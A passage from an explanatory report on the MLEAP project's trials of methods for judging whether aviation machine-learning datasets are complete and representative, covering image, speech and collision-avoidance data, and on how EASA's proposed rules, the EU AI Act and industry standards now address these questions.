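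But that limit may be wrong. If LNE calculated entropy in the usual way, from how often each of 256 brightness levels occurs, the highest possible score is log₂ 256 = 8 bits, however many pixels an image has. This would explain why the maxima were close to 8 for both kinds of image despite their very different sizes. An average of 7 would then be high, and would not be evidence that the images are simple. The indoor explanation was already a guess, given the lack of tags.

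### Speech recordings

LNE compared recordings using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a trained network produces to represent each recording. It tried the similarity metric of Cabitza and colleagues, which should give 100% for two identical sets. With the first network, two copies of the same three recordings scored 85%, and repeat runs gave 88% and 66%. The network apparently produced different embeddings each time.

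LNE then tried three other networks on two sets of three commands. The commands had the same meanings but different wording, such as "Increase the sound" and "Volume up". LNE ran each comparison ten times.

| Network | Average similarity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2 | 86% | 76% | 91% |
| HuBERT | 66% | 63% | 71% |
| SpeechT5 | 52% | 44% | 59% |

The result depended on the network and changed from run to run. Comparing three recordings with three others took ten minutes on a laptop. Simpler distance measures were no better at matching commands with the same meaning. LNE concluded that the embeddings did not capture meaning. It did not try the method on aviation speech.

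Meaning may not have been the right thing to look for. LNE had rejected two older kinds of embedding, i-vectors and x-vectors, because they capture characteristics of the speaker instead of the content. But the ODD includes accent and speech rate, which are characteristics of the speaker, so the rejected embeddings might be better for checking whether recordings cover enough accents. The experiment is therefore good evidence against this metric, which failed even on identical recordings, but weaker evidence against using embeddings to assess speech data.

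### Using the trained model

On MNIST, LNE compared neuron coverage for 6,000 validation images with coverage for the test images. The results were almost identical, which LNE took as a sign that the two sets were similar. LNE also found that at activation thresholds between roughly 0.3 and 0.5, images the model misclassified activated more neurons than average. This could help a team find unusual images, although LNE showed the effect for only one small network.

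On AVI, LNE again found similar coverage in the validation and test images of lightning strikes, and suggested that the sets represented each other fairly well. But the sets contain six and three images, too few for almost any measure to establish representativeness. LNE also saw that much of the network stayed inactive at higher thresholds, and inferred that it had spare capacity and could not have overfitted (memorised its training images). This does not follow, because a large network can memorise 28 images with a fraction of its neurons.

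The feature-space metrics of Mani and colleagues gave mixed results on MNIST. The balance scores were between 0.89 and 1.14, close to the ideal of 1. The score for samples near the centre of each class was good only for a radius below 0.1, and LNE could not explain why it got worse so quickly. The boundary metrics were the most useful because they identified digits that were ambiguous to the model and showed which pairs of classes it confused.

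Little of this worked on AVI. The lightning data have only one class, so there was no class balance or boundary between classes to measure. For technical reasons, LNE could not get embeddings for the dent data. The boundary metrics compare a model's best and second-best guesses, but for dents these were usually two nearly identical boxes around the same dent, so LNE could not define a range of doubtful cases. LNE called the results inconclusive, partly because AVI has to locate damage as well as classify it.

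### Conflicting results on the added images

Augmentation was the only change to the data that LNE examined with several methods, and the results conflicted. PCA suggested that the augmented copies had made the lightning data more complete. But the spread of image entropies widened while the medians stayed about the same, so LNE thought that the copies added little new information. In slides for a July 2024 meeting with industry, EASA (2024) showed the effect on the entropy of each class and called the largest increase "too massive to be beneficial". The slides also compared neuron coverage with and without the copies, a test that LNE could not complete for the final report. Coverage hardly changed, and EASA concluded that the model "does not learn" from the added images. But one would also expect similar coverage if the copies simply looked like the originals.

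Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues give a more general reason for such disagreements in *MLEAP*, the project's executive summary. No method they tested could isolate even a subset of the factors that affect completeness and representativeness. A PCA plot cannot show whether a change in it came from better coverage, from the padding or from the copying itself. They recommend combining several methods with expert analysis. That helps when the methods have different weaknesses, but an expert still needs a way to decide which result to believe.

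A more direct test would be to train one model with the copies and one without, then compare their errors on photographs neither had seen. However, the test set contains only three photographs of lightning strikes.

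## What could an applicant show in practice, and what do the rules now ask for?

Under MLEAP's approach, an applicant makes a documented argument that the data is complete and representative, rather than reporting a score. The applicant uses the operational design domain (ODD) to write data requirements before collecting anything, checks the collected data with several methods, trains the model, and then uses the model's errors to find where the data still falls short. Experts interpret the results at each stage. In MLEAP's final report to EASA, LNE suggests that, as a modest first step, regulators could require designers to document whether they have ensured completeness and representativeness for each factor in the selection grid, which methods they used, and why. Experts would then judge whether that is enough.

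The documentation also has to justify how the dataset balances coverage of rare cases against real proportions. Since applicants seldom know the true distribution of conditions, LNE recommends using the ODD as the reference. This makes the assessment possible, but much of the applicant's case then depends on whether the frequencies written in the ODD are accurate.

LNE links the methods that need no trained model to objectives DA-03 and DA-04 (defining the ODD and the data requirements), and the model-based methods to DM-07 (verifying the data). This division is too neat, because counting images of foggy nights needs no model but is the kind of verification DM-07 requires. The slides of the MLEAP Consortium's *MLEAP Stakeholders Day Conference* (2024) add another objective, DM-08, under which the applicant confirms that both the ODD and the data sets are appropriate.

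### From the ODD to the data, and back

Chapter 7 of the final report sets out a general development process. Its data steps run as follows:

1. The team uses the ODD to identify what will affect data quality, including the expected distribution of samples, the corner cases and the outliers.
2. It estimates the minimum amount of data, early enough to organise more collection. Enriching an existing data set costs far less than starting from nothing, but is not always possible.
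3. It collects and prepares the data, and checks completeness and representativeness.
4. It cleans, balances or augments the data where necessary, then divides it into training, validation and test sets.

The last step contradicts a checklist in the same chapter, which lists augmentation before splitting as an error. If a team makes 20 altered copies of a photograph and then splits the data at random, copies of the same lightning strike will be in both the training and test sets. The model would then be tested on damage it was trained on, which would inflate its score. An applicant should split the data first and augment only the training set.

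According to the checklist, pre-processing should also be as simple as possible, and the team should identify outliers in advance and justify which types it includes and how many of each. The team can also look for wrong labels by finding samples around which the model's answers are unusually unstable. Such instability may mean that the label is wrong or that the model has not learned the case properly. These problems need opposite corrections, so a person has to check the sample.

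Once the model is trained, the team studies how its errors are distributed. In the runway example, fog accounts for 5% of operations, so a model that failed on every foggy image and got everything else right would be 95% accurate. The overall figure would look acceptable, but breaking down the errors by condition would show that the team needs to collect more foggy images. Experts would also have to decide whether the rest of the aircraft system could tolerate those errors.

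When the model misses its targets, the team has to find out whether the cause is the training, the architecture, the data or the specification. MLEAP lists these in order of how much work they take to change, starting with the least. It recommends combining a method that examines the data directly, such as PCA, with one that uses the model, such as Cleanlab. If the data is at fault, the team returns to collection and preparation. The team also goes back if performance drops once the model is in the target system, or if the system's purpose changes. MLEAP did not install its models in target systems, so its advice on those later stages is untested.

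Reusing the test set also makes its results less reliable. The process allows the team to rework the model after seeing test results, and to improve the test data along with the training data. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a model on the same 500 images, and each has a true error rate of 5%. If their errors were independent, the best version would show an error rate of about 3.2% by chance. Real versions share many of their errors, which would make the effect smaller, but the applicant would still report an error rate that is too low. The simplest protection is to keep one test set unused until development ends.

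Chapter 7 also includes an experiment on how far augmentation can replace collecting new data. It used Fashion-MNIST, a public set with 60,000 training pictures of clothing. Adding fewer than 40,000 altered copies improved the model's performance and made it more resistant to small rotations and shifts. When the copies outnumbered the originals, performance fell. The MLEAP team saw a similar decline on the aircraft damage images, but warned that other kinds of augmentation might behave differently.

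MLEAP then removed increasing amounts of the training data to see when accuracy would drop. With the original pictures, accuracy dropped steeply once about 60% were gone. With an augmented set of 1,019,945 pictures, it held up until about 90% were gone, and MLEAP concluded that augmentation had made training more stable. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experiment mostly shows that the augmented copies are redundant. The augmented set has an average of 17 versions of each original. If every original has 17 and pictures are removed at random, about 83% of the originals still have at least one version left after 90% of the pictures are gone. The remaining 102,000 pictures also outnumber the whole original set.

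### The risk-based checklist

LNE also tried a method that resembles an audit. BSA, a trade association of software companies, published it in 2021 as a guide to managing bias in AI. LNE reworded two of its checkpoints as criteria: the distribution of the training data should be reasonably similar to that of the population where the system will operate, and the subpopulations likely to interact with the system should be sufficiently represented.

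To apply them, the assessor states the system's purpose and ODD, chooses the key features, and uses outside sources to describe the target population. The assessor then checks which of the population's classes appear in the data and compares each class's share of the data with its share of the population. LNE scored these comparisons with a ratio from the draft of ISO/IEC 5259-2. A score of 1 means the data is fully representative for that class, a score below 0.5 is generally low, and a score above 1 means the class is over-represented.

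One of LNE's practice sets was VoxCrim, 8,338 recordings of 400 speakers from French television and radio, made for research on identifying criminals by voice. Men made up 72.75% of the data and 48.3% of the population, so their score, the first figure divided by the second, was 1.51. All the speakers belonged to a professional class that makes up 20.4% of the population, so that class should have scored about 4.9. LNE gave it 0.36, which made it seem under-represented, because LNE divided the wrong way round and used the share of journalists alone.

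In VoxCrim, LNE also had to choose whether to compare the speakers with everyone in France or with the prison population, and it chose everyone in France for fairness. An aviation team has a similar choice, because the encounters in which a collision avoidance system has to act are very different from ordinary traffic.

For ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance application, LNE had no figures on how often each kind of encounter occurs. It assumed that no situation was more plausible than another and looked for evenly spread values, which is a test of balance and not of representativeness. The data failed both criteria. The result for distance was the most striking:

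| Distance between aircraft | LNE's risk class | Rows in the table | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–500 feet | Extreme risk or collision | 2,420,640 | 2.56% |
| 501–1,000 feet | High risk | 2,420,640 | 2.56% |
| 1,001–2,000 feet | Average risk | 0 | 0% |
| Over 2,000 feet | Safe | 89,563,680 | 94.87% |

The table contains 39 distances, each with 2,420,640 rows, and none of them lies between 1,001 and 2,000 feet. This gap may be the most useful thing the checklist found, but LNE dismissed it as a glaring error in its own choice of classes, reasoning that such a bias was unlikely in the ACAS Xu data. The designers may have had good reasons for the gap, particularly if the original system interpolates between entries. But a neural network trained on the table has no examples in that interval and could behave differently there.

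Other verdicts are also doubtful. LNE thought the angles were concentrated around zero, but its figures exactly match those of 41 equally spaced angles covering a full circle. It treated intruders with zero speed as unrealistic because they would stall, although helicopters and many drones can hover. It also examined each input separately, while acknowledging that collision risk depends on all of them together.

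Women made 25.3% of the recordings in the speech data. LNE compared this with an international figure of 4.9% for pilots, controllers and maintenance technicians combined, and judged the data inadequate. When the roles are separated, women made 5.6% of the pilots' recordings, close to the 5% in LNE's reference, but 49.5% of the controllers', against a reference of 20%. The expected share for this mix of pilots and controllers is about 12%, so women are over-represented by a factor of about two, rather than the factor of five suggested by the combined figure.

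The MUP search described in the previous section found too few women with certain accents. Both findings can be right, because the checklist finding concerns only the total number of women. A team that relied on the checklist alone might cut recordings of women when it needed more from women with those accents. LNE could not properly assess the 67 accents because it had no reference figures for them. It is also unclear which data LNE used, because it named the open ATCO2 set but counted 101 hours of recordings, and the MLEAP Consortium lists ATCO2 at 1 hour 6 minutes.

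LNE warned that its results demonstrated the method and did not measure data quality, because it had relied on common sense where an applicant would need experts. LNE found no barrier to using the checklist on any application, which seems right if the applicant treats it as a list of questions. The checklist requires the team to name its target population and look for outside figures, but it provides no thresholds, and its scores are easy to misread.

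### Tables, images and speech

An applicant can make the strongest case for a component such as ACAS Xu, which has few inputs and a fully specified ODD. The applicant can count every combination in the table and show which intervals lack examples. It can then use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a network behaves as required across a range of inputs, including values between the training examples. Numalis used a tool called Nnenum to check ten safety properties. The tool proved seven and found counter-examples to the other three. It could not show how much of the input range was unsafe, so an applicant would still need to locate the dangerous regions and provide a fallback for them.

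Because nobody can list every possible image, an applicant can show coverage only of the conditions it has labelled, such as light, weather and type of damage. With those labels, it can search for missing combinations of conditions, compare proportions with the ODD, and report the error rate for each condition. It can also show that it has looked for near-duplicates and kept the three data sets independent. Entropy, PCA and neuron coverage may then suggest where to look for problems that the labels miss, but the tests on aircraft damage give little reason to treat any of them as proof.

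LNE concluded that methods for classification systems were reasonably well developed, but methods for speech transcription were much less so. Several of the model-based measures assume that each input belongs to one class, whereas a transcript is a sequence of words. An applicant can still count speakers by gender, role and accent, and measure noise and speech rate. But LNE found no reliable way to show that the recordings themselves were varied enough. It suggested checking whether accent or gender changed the network's activation patterns, but did not try this.

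Error rates give more direct evidence. MLEAP ran one of its transcription models on recordings from ATCOSIM, an open set of simulated air traffic control speech. The target was a word error rate of 10%, but the average was 91% for German accents, 88% for Swiss German and 90% for Swiss French. The model's good results on the original data did not carry over, but accent was not necessarily the cause. The project's own recordings included plenty of French-accented English, yet the model did about as badly on Swiss French speakers as on Germans. Differences in vocabulary or recording conditions might explain more, and the team would need to separate these effects before deciding what data to collect.

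### What the rules ask for

EASA has begun to turn its guidance into rules. It published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposal's full title includes detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness and "acceptable means of compliance", which MLEAP had looked for. In EU aviation law, these are methods that EASA has accepted in advance, although an applicant may propose others.

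An NPA is a consultation text and is not binding. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports a three-month consultation and a second NPA, planned for 2026, that would apply the general framework to each part of aviation. The changes could be broad, since EASA's terms of reference list the regulations on aircrew, air traffic controllers, air traffic management, drone airspace and aerodromes among those to amend.

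In a 2026 paper for ICAO, the UN's aviation body, EASA describes AI assurance as evidence that a system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". Assurance includes controls on the collection, selection, labelling, quality and representativeness of data. The summary doesn't mention completeness. However, an applicant could hardly show that a system works throughout its domain without considering whether the data covers that domain. MLEAP's influence on these rules is probably indirect. The MLEAP Consortium's slides show the project as one of the sources for EASA's AI guidance, alongside industry standards work and early applications.

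The proposal stems from the EU's AI Act. Article 10 requires the data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Developers must also identify gaps in the data and ways to address them. This is close to MLEAP's process, but "intended purpose" is much less specific than an ODD with ranges and frequencies. Article 10 also allows data sets to have the required properties in combination, whereas EASA's Concept Paper asks applicants to consider completeness and representativeness in each of the training, validation and test sets. EU legislators settled the text of the Act before MLEAP published its final report, so they could not have drawn on the report's findings.

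Article 10 applies only indirectly to AI safety components in aviation products that fall under the EU's aviation safety law, so an applicant would meet it through EASA's rules. The Act exempts these components from most of its own requirements, but Article 108 obliges the Commission to take those requirements into account when it adopts certain aviation rules. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response, and hopes to extend the same framework later to parts of aviation that Article 108 does not cover.

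Article 10 also requires developers to examine data for biases that could affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, which may be less familiar to aviation engineers. In a November 2025 presentation, EASA showed this duty alongside its own objectives. Safety and fairness overlap in speech transcription, because a system that makes more errors with a particular accent is unfair to controllers who have it and may also put aircraft at risk.

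The industry standard for developing and assuring aircraft systems that use machine learning is behind schedule. EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, is writing it as ED-324 with SAE International, which will publish the same text as ARP6983. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on the draft until mid-September that year. But in June 2026, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the standard as under development. EUROCAE also plans a report of supporting information for June 2027, so applicants may have to wait longer for detailed help applying the standard.

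ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 5259-2 in November 2024. It is voluntary and does not replace EASA's objectives. LNE's trials of the representativeness ratio in the draft standard suggest that the ratio is useful only where reliable population figures exist.

All of this depends on defining the operational domain and the ODD. The preprint of *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025), by outside researchers, objects that EASA makes both central to learning assurance but gives developers no further guidance on defining them. The preprint was submitted on the day EASA published the NPA, so the criticism concerns the earlier guidance. MLEAP had similarly found no off-the-shelf method for setting clear requirements before data collection.

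The later version, *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), proposes a way to fill the gap. The team first describes how people will use the system, then defines its operational domain and divides its work into functions. From these it derives the ODD of the machine-learning component, so an inspector can trace each parameter back to its origin. The paper demonstrates the method on collision avoidance, which the 2026 work on coverage-driven verification also used as its example. A camera would be a harder test because it adds image parameters.
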